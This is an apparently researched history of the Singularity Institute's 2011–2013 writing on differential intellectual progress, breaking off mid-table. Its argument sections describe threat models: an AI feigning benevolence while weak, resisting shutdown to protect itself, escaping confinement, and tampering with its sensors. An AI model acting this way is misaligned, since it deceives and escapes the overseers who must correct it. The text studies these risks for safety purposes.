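# Differential intellectual progress in the Singularity Institute's strategy writing, 2011–2013

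## The Singularity Institute and its strategy writing, 2011–2013

Differential intellectual progress is a strategy for reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It holds that work on safety, philosophy and strategy should progress ahead of work that makes AI systems more capable. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, developed it between 2011 and 2013. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and some of its older web pages now carry the new name.

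Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" in its old name is the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, after which past experience is little use for forecasting. In 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute $100,000, and it began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. By August 2011, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Summit was drawing about 1,000 people. LessWrong, the online forum on rationality that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, had more than 100,000 visitors a month.

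The institute's research staff was very small. According to notes from its February 2011 conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (Open Philanthropy, 2011), Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were looking for academic venues for the institute's ideas, and Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were preparing papers for a conference at Google. When the researcher Luke Muehlhauser became executive director that November, he said that the research team "took a hit" from losing him.

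The Singularity Institute raised $250,000 in a fundraising drive in the summer of 2011. Muehlhauser guessed in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that a fifth or a quarter of this came through the Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote to popularise rational thinking.

In its plan, the institute called itself the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. This was true only in a narrow sense, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also worked on AI as one of several dangers. The two groups often collaborated.

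### The worry about advanced AI

The institute studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Its researchers thought AGI might well arrive within the century, and that events might then move very fast. The reason came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people could, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task, and that those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase the institute used to mean a rapid rise from human-level AI to far greater intelligence, driven by AI improving AI.

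Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short abstract from January of that year, gave four grounds for expecting such a rise to be quick:

- Software can move to faster hardware as soon as someone builds it, whereas brains run at a fixed speed. If programming is what holds AI back, there may already be enough computing power, on the day the first AGI works, to run it much faster than a human thinks.
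- Copying a finished program is cheap, so the number of digital minds can grow until it fills the available machines.
- Programmers can edit and test variants of a program far more quickly than anyone can vary a brain.
- Once an AI is better at AI design than the team that built it, each improvement also improves the thing that makes the improvements.

Salamon and Bostrom concluded that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff was "comparatively small, although non-negligible", but did not quantify it. By their figures, humanity in early prehistory took about a million years to add enough output to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and in the modern world economy it takes ninety minutes. They used these figures only to show that innovation could go faster than it does today, and said explicitly that past accelerations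 do not prove AI will bring another. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected a slower and more gradual transition.

The institute worried that a very powerful AI might destroy what humans value incidentally, while pursuing something else, if its makers had not built it to preserve those things. Speed alone would not make AI dangerous. Salamon and Bostrom compared such destruction to the way people pave over forests because they have other uses for the land, not because they hate the trees. An AI that is good at rearranging matter to suit its goals could probably serve them better by rearranging humans and the resources they live on. They also did not expect the goals to be well chosen, because many different goals can serve as workable stand-ins in an early design. An AI with any of these goals would have reason to act benevolently while it was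 still weak, so its makers could easily miss the error. In an interview that MIRI (2011) published that September, Muehlhauser gave the example of a sufficiently powerful AI told to maximise pleasure. It might turn most of the Earth into computing machinery, killing everyone, in order to run vast numbers of tiny digital minds that repeat a single pleasant experience for ever.

An outcome like that is an existential risk, meaning it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People close to the institute disagreed about how large the risk was. In the comments under the first post of Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a series on LessWrong, a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute reported that colleagues there had separately estimated the probabilities that AI is possible this century, that it then improves itself explosively, and that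 the explosion ends in disaster. Each estimate was between 20% and 80%, and the researcher remembered the product as between 10% and 20%. The researcher thought the Singularity Institute's staff were more worried than that, and agreed with them. These figures were guesses recalled from memory, so they are weak evidence of the actual risk, but they show that someone could take the danger seriously while thinking disaster was far from certain.

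"Friendly AI" was the institute's name for the remedy, an advanced AI with stable goals that are good for humanity. Muehlhauser contrasted it with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which restrict a robot's behavior without changing its goals. He argued that an AI far more intelligent than its makers would eventually find a way round any such restraint, so its own goals have to match people's from the start. Switching off a dangerous system would not be enough either, because other teams would be only months or years behind the one that built it.

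The texts of these years also often discuss whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer copy of a particular brain. An emulated person could think much faster than a biological one and keep backup copies. Muehlhauser thought emulated or otherwise enhanced humans might be needed for the harder parts of Friendly AI. The institute still concentrated on AI, partly because it saw dozens of theoretical problems that people could work on at once, without the enormous computing power that emulation would require.

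### Muehlhauser and the other authors

Muehlhauser wrote or co-wrote most of the strategy texts, and his arrival is the main reason they appeared when they did. He had studied psychology, found that he learned faster alone, and later ran a blog and a podcast on which he interviewed philosophers and scientists. The institute noticed him through his posts on LessWrong, including one in March 2011 on how the institute could get its work into mainstream cognitive science journals. He became an intern in April. He and the rest of the staff spent more than a hundred hours on the strategic plan, one of his early projects. The institute hired him as a researcher on 1 September, and in November he took over its management from Michael Vassar, who was leaving to start a personalised medicine company.

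Muehlhauser found that outsiders could hardly get at the institute's ideas. Many were in the essays that Yudkowsky had posted almost daily between 2006 and 2009, which few busy researchers were going to read. The rest, as Muehlhauser put it, existed in "blog posts, emails, and human brains". He estimated that 30 to 40 papers could be written from conceptual work already done. People who had come to believe that Friendly AI mattered would ask what the technical research agenda was, he recalled in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), and the institute had no document to give them. He had proposed writing one almost as soon as he arrived.

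He had first urged a large push into academic journals, but he gave up the idea within weeks of moving to the Bay Area. He reasoned that more people read Yudkowsky's posts and Bostrom's online drafts than read the journals, and that reviewers tend to balk at ideas that sound strange. Publication also took between four months and two years, and much of an author's work came after the important part was finished. Most of the strategy writing therefore appeared as blog posts, with comments from readers instead of review by referees. This was faster, but it also meant that many of the arguments were published in a provisional state. The institute still published in journals and academic books, and by March 2012 it had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced from 2001 to 2011.

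Of the other authors, Yudkowsky had done the most to shape the ideas. He had written the institute's first long treatment of Friendly AI in 2001 and a widely read essay on AI as a global risk in 2008. In 2011, however, he was spending much of his time on rationality training and planned to return to AI full-time once a separate organisation had taken that over. Salamon, a researcher, worked on the intelligence explosion and, with Shulman, on brain emulation. Shulman joined the paid research staff in 2011 after volunteering for a long time. He had a philosophy degree from Harvard and, according to a biography at World Transformed, had worked at a hedge fund and a law firm. His papers dealt with arms control and the different routes to machine intelligence. Louie Helm, another former volunteer, became director of development on the same day that Muehlhauser became a researcher, and wrote with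 him on machine ethics. Helm had earlier persuaded a hesitant Muehlhauser to apply.

### The texts in order

The strategic plan of August 2011, which the board ratified, came first. It sets organisational goals for research, fundraising and management. Estimating the level of AI risk is one of dozens of items in the plan.

Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* followed late in 2011. This long post, written for capable people who wanted to work on the problem but did not know where to begin, is essentially a list of open questions in three groups: safe designs for AI, safe goals for AI, and strategy. One strategic question is which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, the question that differential intellectual progress is meant to answer. Muehlhauser called the list a "first step" and warned that he had probably stated all the problems poorly. He sent newcomers to *Facing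 the Singularity*, an online book for general readers that he was then writing in instalments, which set out the main points more briefly and plainly. The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Luke Muehlhauser*, mentions the book alongside a list of frequently asked questions about the singularity.

In March 2012 Muehlhauser began *AI Risk and Opportunity* on LessWrong's discussion board. The series was meant to ask what someone who already accepted both the danger and the promise of AI should do. He wanted many people to work on the question because nobody can try several intelligence explosions and keep the one that works best, so people have to do the thinking beforehand. The first post is a table of contents with a long list of questions, some from a workshop that followed the 2011 Summit. The questions range from how hard Friendly AI is to build to whether one could do the research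 on a floating settlement at sea.

The next posts were historical. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), published a timeline of early ideas from 1863 to 1993. The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai doubted that it had been worth Muehlhauser's time, since he thought knowing who first had an idea does little to settle what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce hero worship and show how often people had reached the same conclusions independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but admitted that he had not. In April the series returned to strategy, with one post on the questions its readers most wanted answered and another that aimed to analyse the future with a probability tree.

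"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is the most academic of the texts, and the one in which Muehlhauser and Salamon defined differential intellectual progress. It grew out of Salamon's abstract with Bostrom, which already ended with a call for research on stable, human-friendly designs and on ways to make an AI arms race less likely. Muehlhauser invited comments from LessWrong in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* while the chapter was still under peer review, and a preprint was online by 31 March 2012. The volume that contains the chapter, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013), has a copyright date of 2012, but Springer published the hardcover on 13 April 2013. Writers therefore cite the chapter under either year, and Muehlhauser used 2013.

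The later texts were more practical. In June 2012 Muehlhauser started another LessWrong series, "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction", of short proposals for projects that donations could fund. One proposed project was the document on open problems in Friendly AI. "How can I reduce existential risk from AI?" followed on 13 November 2012 as a guide for individuals who wanted to help and were choosing between kinds of work.

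The strategy writing of 2013 is mostly posts on single questions. "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI" (27 September), for example, considers making humans more intelligent first. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from 27 October, a speaker for the institute defends putting technical research ahead of further strategy research.

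## What differential intellectual progress means and the argument for it

Muehlhauser and Salamon built their strategy on a proposal from Bostrom's 2002 survey, *Existential Risks*. Towards the end of the survey, Bostrom asked what people could do about technologies that might cause an existential disaster. He thought that banning them, the obvious answer, would often fail.

### Bostrom's proposal of 2002

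Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so a ban would be very hard to enforce completely, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But a single breach of a ban on destructive nanobots, microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, could kill everyone.

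People have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He cared most about beneficial technologies that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack.

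Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to get early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it would reduce other risks. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that little time would pass between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate defences against them. But getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would greatly help with brain emulation, if that turned out to be the better route to superintelligence.

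This argument is about the order in which superintelligence and other technologies should arrive, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon asked what should come before superintelligence. Someone can consistently want superintelligence before nanotechnology and safety research before superintelligence, but each year of waiting for safety research prolongs exposure to dangers that a superintelligence might have removed.

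### The wider definition

In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon quoted Bostrom's recommendation and added that developing technologies in the right order was not enough, because a good outcome from an intelligence explosion also seemed to depend on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone built the first AGI. Decision theory is the mathematical study of how an agent should choose between actions, and value theory is the philosophical study of what is good. An AI that redesigns itself needs a sound way to judge whether the new design will serve its goals, and its makers need to know which goals to give it. Bostrom's term did not cover this work because the answers would be theorems and philosophical arguments, not technologies in the ordinary sense.

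They called the wider strategy differential intellectual progress and defined it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Bostrom's proposal is a special case. For AI, the strategy means that work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so that "we develop safe superhuman AIs before we develop (arbitrary) superhuman AIs". An arbitrary AI here is one with whatever goals its makers happened to give it.

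The definition mentions both speed and order, but survival depends on the order. Safety research could move faster than capability research and still finish second if it started later or had further to go.

The phrase itself seems to date from between the end of 2011 and March 2012. In *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*, posted to LessWrong on 13 November 2011, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), said that he and Salamon had been struggling to write a short academic overview. One paragraph could take several days, because it had to compress a whole field and cite the right handful of works. They decided to post the text in pieces and collect corrections, following the Polymath Project, in which mathematicians work on a problem together online. The first draft got as far as the step from digital intelligence to an intelligence explosion, and stopped before reaching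 any recommendations.

A few weeks later, in *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser still used Bostrom's term, but he already had the wider idea, since he wrote that people needed to solve a set of problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy before the singularity. The 2012 chapter cites this post for the claim about decision theory and value theory. The new phrase appears in the complete draft that preceded the March 2012 preprint, and one LessWrong reader quoted the definition to question it.

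Later writers used the phrase loosely, and the research group Convergence Analysis tried to clarify the terms. It treated differential technological development as one part of differential intellectual progress, and both as parts of a broader "differential progress", which also includes changes that are not mainly intellectual, such as the spread of democracy. "Progress" is an awkward word here because it has to cover harmful developments too. Convergence Analysis also pointed out that reducing risk is not the same as doing good overall. Delaying a very slightly risky technology that would make many people much better off would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake.

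### The argument of the 2012 chapter

The definition does not explain why safety has to come first. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument for that has six steps:

1. There is a significant probability that people will build AGI this century. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not name a date, because they thought that experts often predict AI little better than chance. They also did not assume that computer chips would keep improving at their past rate.
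2. AGI would probably lead fairly quickly to machines far more intelligent than people. To the reasons that Salamon had given with Bostrom in 2011, the chapter adds that copies of one AI could share the same goals. A person whose salary rises a hundredfold cannot buy a hundred times as many productive hours in a day. A group of AI copies could do so for any task that divides into parts, and could invest the gains in more AI development.
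3. With most possible goals, such a machine would be disastrous for humans, if only as a side effect. It would also try to protect itself, because a machine that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals.
4. Confining the machine only delays the danger.
5. If the first attempt fails, there may not be a second.
6. Safety research therefore has to be ready before the first superhuman AI is.

The third step depends on a view about human values that Muehlhauser set out more fully in *So You Want to Save the World*, using a summary by the researcher Daniel Dewey. Information about what is good seems complicated and hard to reduce to a simple rule, so an AI is unlikely to end up with values much like ours by luck, and giving it such values deliberately would take a lot of work. The third step would fail if human values were simple, or if any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and adopt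 them.

For the fourth step, Muehlhauser drew on the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that a perfectly sealed AI is either impossible or pointless, because a useful AI must affect people in some way, if only by letting them observe it. Muehlhauser did not think this settled the matter. He cited a detailed proposal for an AI that only answers questions, and left open whether it could work. But its makers would have to confine every superhuman AI that anyone built, for as long as it existed, and a single escape could defeat the purpose of confining the others.

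The argument depends most on its fifth step. Engineers have made cars much safer by studying crashes, and nobody needed a complete theory of road safety before selling the first car. If people could learn about AI in the same way, safety research could follow somewhat behind capability research and correct its mistakes. Muehlhauser and Salamon's first four steps are mostly reasons to think that people could not. A machine that is much more capable than its makers, has different goals and protects itself will not let them try again. Bostrom had already said that trial and error is futile for existential risks in general.

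One reader of the draft objected that people had already failed to make AI safe countless times, and were still here. This is a fair correction to the wording, because people can learn from a failure in a weak system. The fifth step is about the first failure in a system that people can no longer stop. How much people can learn about strong systems from weak ones depends partly on how similar the systems are and how much time separates them. If an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, as Salamon and Bostrom expected, earlier tests may not reveal the most important error.

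None of the steps has to be certain, because a moderate probability of extinction justifies a good deal of preparation, particularly when very few people are working on it. But a low probability at any step lowers the probability of the whole chain.

### The race between safety and capability

Muehlhauser gave a simpler version to general readers in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Singularity*. He compared humanity to a boulder balanced on a mountain peak, which cannot stay there and may roll down any side. One side was extinction. Another was a stable worldwide dictatorship that stopped science, which he thought unlikely. He hoped for a third, a controlled intelligence explosion.

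The chapter repeats the definition and then restates it as a race between safety research and capability research, which humanity wins if safety comes first and loses if capability does. Muehlhauser wrote that capability research was winning and "in fact is pulling ahead". His only support was that humanity was pushing harder on capability, and he gave no figures for staff or money. The claim is still hard to doubt, since in 2012 AI was an established academic field and a growing industry, while the Singularity Institute had a small research staff.

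He introduced the race with the words "To oversimplify". The picture is misleading in one important way, because a safe superhuman AI needs both kinds of research. A theory of good goals has no effect until someone builds a machine that can pursue them, whereas capability research alone can produce a dangerous AI. Safety research therefore has to be ready by the time someone can build a superhuman AI. The two fields also share ideas and people, so progress in one can speed up the other.

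A small model with invented numbers makes the race easier to examine, though neither Muehlhauser nor Salamon used it. Suppose that safety needs 600 researcher-years and superhuman capability needs 2,000, where a researcher-year is the work one person does in a year. Suppose also that ten people work on safety and 50 on capability. Dividing the researcher-years by the number of people gives the years each side needs.

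| | Safety staff | Capability staff | Years to safety | Years to capability | Finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 | Capability |
| Double the safety staff | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 | Safety |
| Cut the capability staff | 10 | 30 | 60 | 67 | Safety |

At the starting point, capability research finishes 20 years before safety research, although it has more than three times as much work to do. It also pulls ahead in Muehlhauser's sense. After ten years, capability research is 25% complete and safety research is 17% complete. After twenty years, the figures are 50% and 33%.

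Safety finishes first if there are more than three safety researchers for every ten capability researchers, because 600 divided by 2,000 is 0.3. With 50 people on capability, the two sides tie at 15 people on safety. With ten on safety, they tie at about 33 on capability. Hiring five safety researchers therefore does as much to close the gap as removing 17 capability researchers, because the safety field is so small that a few more people make a large proportional difference.

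Slowing dangerous work and speeding up helpful work both count as differential intellectual progress. Bostrom had explicitly included slowing dangerous technologies, and Convergence Analysis read the wider terms the same way. It tentatively suggested that speeding up helpful work is often better, partly because attempts to restrict research provoke resistance. The definition requires only that progress happen in the right order, so it doesn't determine which method to use.

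Sometimes one method would not be enough. If safety work needed 1,000 researcher-years, doubling its staff would cut the time to 50 years, which is still ten years too late. Cutting the capability staff to 30 would also fail, because safety would take 100 years and capability 67. Doing both would work, because safety would then take 50 years and capability 67. If the capability staff instead started at 50 and grew by 5% a year, capability would be finished in about 22 and a half years, and 20 safety researchers could not complete even the original 600 researcher-years of work by then. Nobody in 2012 knew how much work either side needed, or even whether researcher-years were a sensible unit for unsolved problems in philosophy.

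### The dispute over the intelligence explosion

The model omits the second step of the argument, in which AI begins to do the research. Many critics have attacked that step by denying that machines will reach human-level intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach that level, but disputes what is supposed to happen next.

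Thorstad disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. This requires very fast growth for a long time. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Growth is much faster in Bostrom's 2014 model, where intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, increases a thousandfold in less than 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

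Fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to give strong reasons to think the growth will last, not just a few suggestive considerations.

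One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using vastly more labour and capital.

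These examples are a good reason not to treat an explosion as the default. They do not show that one is unlikely, because AI could also enormously increase the amount of research effort. Thorstad acknowledges that machines may have many advantages as researchers, but objects that each unit of their effort would achieve less and less.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the extra effort can outpace the extra difficulty in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It considers only improvements in software, such as better network designs and training methods, which do not have to wait for new chip factories. Forethought argues that soon after AI systems can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers, so progress will be much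 faster than it is today. It then uses a simple economic model to examine whether progress would keep accelerating.

To model such a feedback loop, let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as efficient does twice as much research per day. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each takes only about 71% as long, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long, and the explosion fizzles out. Ideas can therefore become steadily harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires.

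The history of computer chips, Thorstad's own example, shows how this could happen. Capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. To keep that pace constant while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or roughly four doublings. This gives an *r* of about 5. If better chips could have done the research themselves, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. But this calculation is about hardware, and nobody knows whether software will behave the same way. Thorstad also doubts that a millionfold gain in computing capacity means a millionfold gain in intelligence in any sense the argument can use.

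Muehlhauser and Salamon's strategy needs AI to become powerful enough, soon enough, that people cannot correct a serious mistake. This could happen with less extreme growth than the kind Thorstad attacks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that, even on conservative assumptions, a century's worth of technological progress is likely to take place within ten years. This is much slower than in Bostrom's model, where intelligence becomes infinite in 18 months, but it would still leave governments and researchers about a tenth of the usual time to notice problems and fix them.

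AI doing AI research has also become much less speculative since 2012. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI systems have designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, one of the basic operations in AI, and help write the code for new AI systems. Leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI do more of the work of building its successor. These developments confirm that the feedback loop has begun, but not that *r* is above 1.

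Even a single jump in research effort, with no further acceleration, could determine whether safety or capability research finishes first. Suppose that in the tenth year of the model, automated researchers multiply the capability workforce by ten, from the equivalent of 50 people to 500. The remaining 1,500 researcher-years of capability work would then take three years instead of 30. Safety research would still have 500 researcher-years left, and finishing in those three years would take the equivalent of about 167 people. Whether it did would depend on how many of the automated researchers their owners assigned to safety.

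## The research problems that were to be solved first, and the objection that it was too early

Muehlhauser gave his fullest account of the safety research that had to come first in *So You Want to Save the World*, which lists about thirty open problems in three groups.

The group on safe architectures covers how to build an AI, whatever its goals, including how to confine it, how it should judge changes to its own design, and how confident it should be in a mathematical statement that it has not had time to prove. The group on safe goals includes whose values should count, how to work out what people would want on reflection, and how to compare outcomes if the universe is infinite. An infinite universe may already contain infinite good and bad, in which case no action changes the total. The strategy group includes forecasting technology, avoiding an AI arms race, dealing with governments,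 and deciding which research results are too dangerous to publish.

Many of the technical questions assume an AI with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Muehlhauser favoured this design because people who could read the function would know roughly what the AI would try to do. He thought an AI without one would be hard to predict, but he allowed that some other safe design might exist.

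### Why the problems needed defining

Most of the problems did not yet have a mathematical formulation. Muehlhauser quoted the mathematician Richard Bellman's observation that turning a verbal problem into a precise mathematical one is itself a major difficulty. He took some hope from cases where a single person had managed it, such as Claude Shannon, whose 1948 work gave the vague word "information" a precise definition. In Shannon's theory, the result of a fair coin toss carries exactly one bit, and engineers can calculate how many bits a telephone line can carry, a problem nobody could have posed before the definition existed. Muehlhauser thought that "friendly" was still vague, and he did not rule out that the idea was incoherent.

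One item on the list, the "five-and-ten problem", concerns how a program should reason about choices that it is not going to make. A program has to choose between $5 and $10, and it knows that it always takes the larger sum. When it considers taking the $5, it infers that the $5 would then have to be the larger sum, and so it takes the $5. A reader complained that Muehlhauser's post had described a different problem under this name.

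Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, had already discussed what its research had achieved in a phone conversation whose transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced papers or tools that were likely to make AI friendly. Tallinn said that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

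In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser picked out four technical problems for general readers, but they need more explanation than the sentence or two he gave each.

### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself has to decide whether to switch on a new version. Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam, and its one rule is to open a gate only after proving that this will flood nobody. It designs a faster successor with the same rule and the same system of logic. It can't check all the successor's future decisions one by one, because an AI that could work them all out in advance wouldn't need the successor. Instead, it has to be able to conclude in general that any opening the successor proves safe is in fact safe.

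The mathematician Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that rules this out. If a logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof, the system can already prove the statement itself. Let S be the statement that opening the gate is safe. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct, and which means "if L has a proof, then S is true".

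1. If L has a proof, then S has a proof too. The system can confirm that the proof of L exists, and L states that S follows from its existence.
2. Suppose that the system also accepts that if S has a proof, then S is true.
3. Putting these together, if L has a proof, then S is true. This is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, S is true.

None of these steps uses the water level. The system would prove that the opening was safe even if the opening was about to drown the town, and it could prove that 0 = 1 in the same way. An AI that trusted all proofs in its own logic would therefore be using a logic in which every statement has a proof.

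The obvious solution is to give each successor a weaker logic than its parent, but this works for only a limited number of generations. A system that uses ordinary arithmetic, plus the assumption that arithmetic's proofs are reliable, can trust a successor that uses ordinary arithmetic alone. Each successor has one assumption fewer than its parent, so an AI that starts with a hundred such assumptions can approve only a hundred generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

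Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical workarounds for the obstacle in simple cases. One had the odd side effect of making the AI believe that a standard foundation of mathematics was contradictory. In Yudkowsky (2013), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post introducing their draft paper, he acknowledged that the content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared the work to computer chess, arguing that a programmer who could not say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would not understand the game well enough to build a chess computer with limited power.

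Yudkowsky also explained that he wanted proofs, rather than the tests engineers usually rely on, because small risks accumulate. If every self-modification had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 10% after a hundred modifications and 63% after a thousand. A proof has no such risk at each step, provided that its assumptions are true. He did not think proofs would guarantee that an AI was safe, because someone could still prove the wrong thing.

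The obstacle applies only to AIs that must prove their actions correct. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors, but the paper sketches some first results of that kind.

### Keeping a goal when the model of the world changes

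People can only write a goal for an AI using concepts that they and the AI share. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered what happens when the AI later adopts a better theory that lacks those concepts. His example is an AI that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the AI then learns quantum physics, its new model of the world may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the goal no longer determines which states are good.

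De Blanc rejected defining the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings because people care about the world outside the machine. Such a definition would avoid the problem, since the sensors stay the same when the theory changes, but an AI whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees can succeed by tampering with the thermometer.

His own method translates the old goal into the new model, and he tried it on a very small case. An AI believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five places.

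De Blanc looked for a map from the new model's five places to the old model's four, and another map back, that would let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. With a good pair of maps, the AI can translate its position into the old model, predict there what a step to the left will do, translate the answer back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the AI will see. A simple search program started from random maps and improved them gradually. The best result of ten runs matched each new end with the corresponding old end and divided the new middle place almost equally between the two old middle places. The new right end therefore received the full value of the old one, as most people would expect.

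This was an easy case, because the right end looks the same in both models. Suppose the goal had instead been the third of the four places, which is both third from the left and next to the right end. In the five-place model, those are two different places. De Blanc's map would give full value to the place next to the right end and about half as much to the third from the left, but nothing in either model shows which one the programmers meant. He called his method ad hoc, and it is far too slow for large models.

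The computer scientist Bill Hibbard took a related approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). In his design, the AI first infers a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model, which removes the incentive to fool its own sensors. But the programmers have to write the goal before they have seen the model, so they can only describe what they care about and rely on the AI to find the structure in its model that fits the description. This step fails when the description refers to atoms and the AI's theory doesn't contain any.

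### Turning human preferences into a utility function

The third problem is supplying the AI's utility function. This problem would remain even if people knew how to build an AI that kept its goals, because humans do not seem to have a utility function that a programmer could copy.

An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky shows the difficulty. They offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and four in five took the 3,000. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, about two in three chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

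No utility function fits both of these majority choices. If getting nothing has a value of zero, someone who prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 values 3,000 at more than 80% of the value of 4,000. If the same person prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, then 20% of the value of 4,000 is more than 25% of the value of 3,000. Multiplying both sides by four makes 80% of the value of 4,000 more than the value of 3,000, which contradicts the first choice. An AI meant to serve this person has to treat at least one of the choices as a mistake, and the choices do not indicate which.

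Economists and computer scientists had methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, but Muehlhauser noted that these covered only narrow subjects, such as the preferences relevant to one piece of decision software. The institute's most ambitious alternative was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004, in which an AI would learn what people value, then work out what they would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. Muehlhauser admitted that philosophers had mostly shown which ways of extrapolating values fail, and that nobody had a procedure that might plausibly work. It was also unclear whether people who thought for long enough would come to hold more similar values. If they didn't, somebody would have to decide whose values the AI should follow.

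### Acting while unsure about values

People might have to build an AI before they had settled what is good, so Muehlhauser also wanted a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to dam a valley. It assigns a 60% probability to the view that only human welfare matters and 40% to the view that wildlife matters most. The numbers show how good each option is under each view, and the last column is their probability-weighted average.

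| | Only humans matter (60%) | Wildlife matters most (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Small dam | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| No dam | 0 | 10 | 4 |

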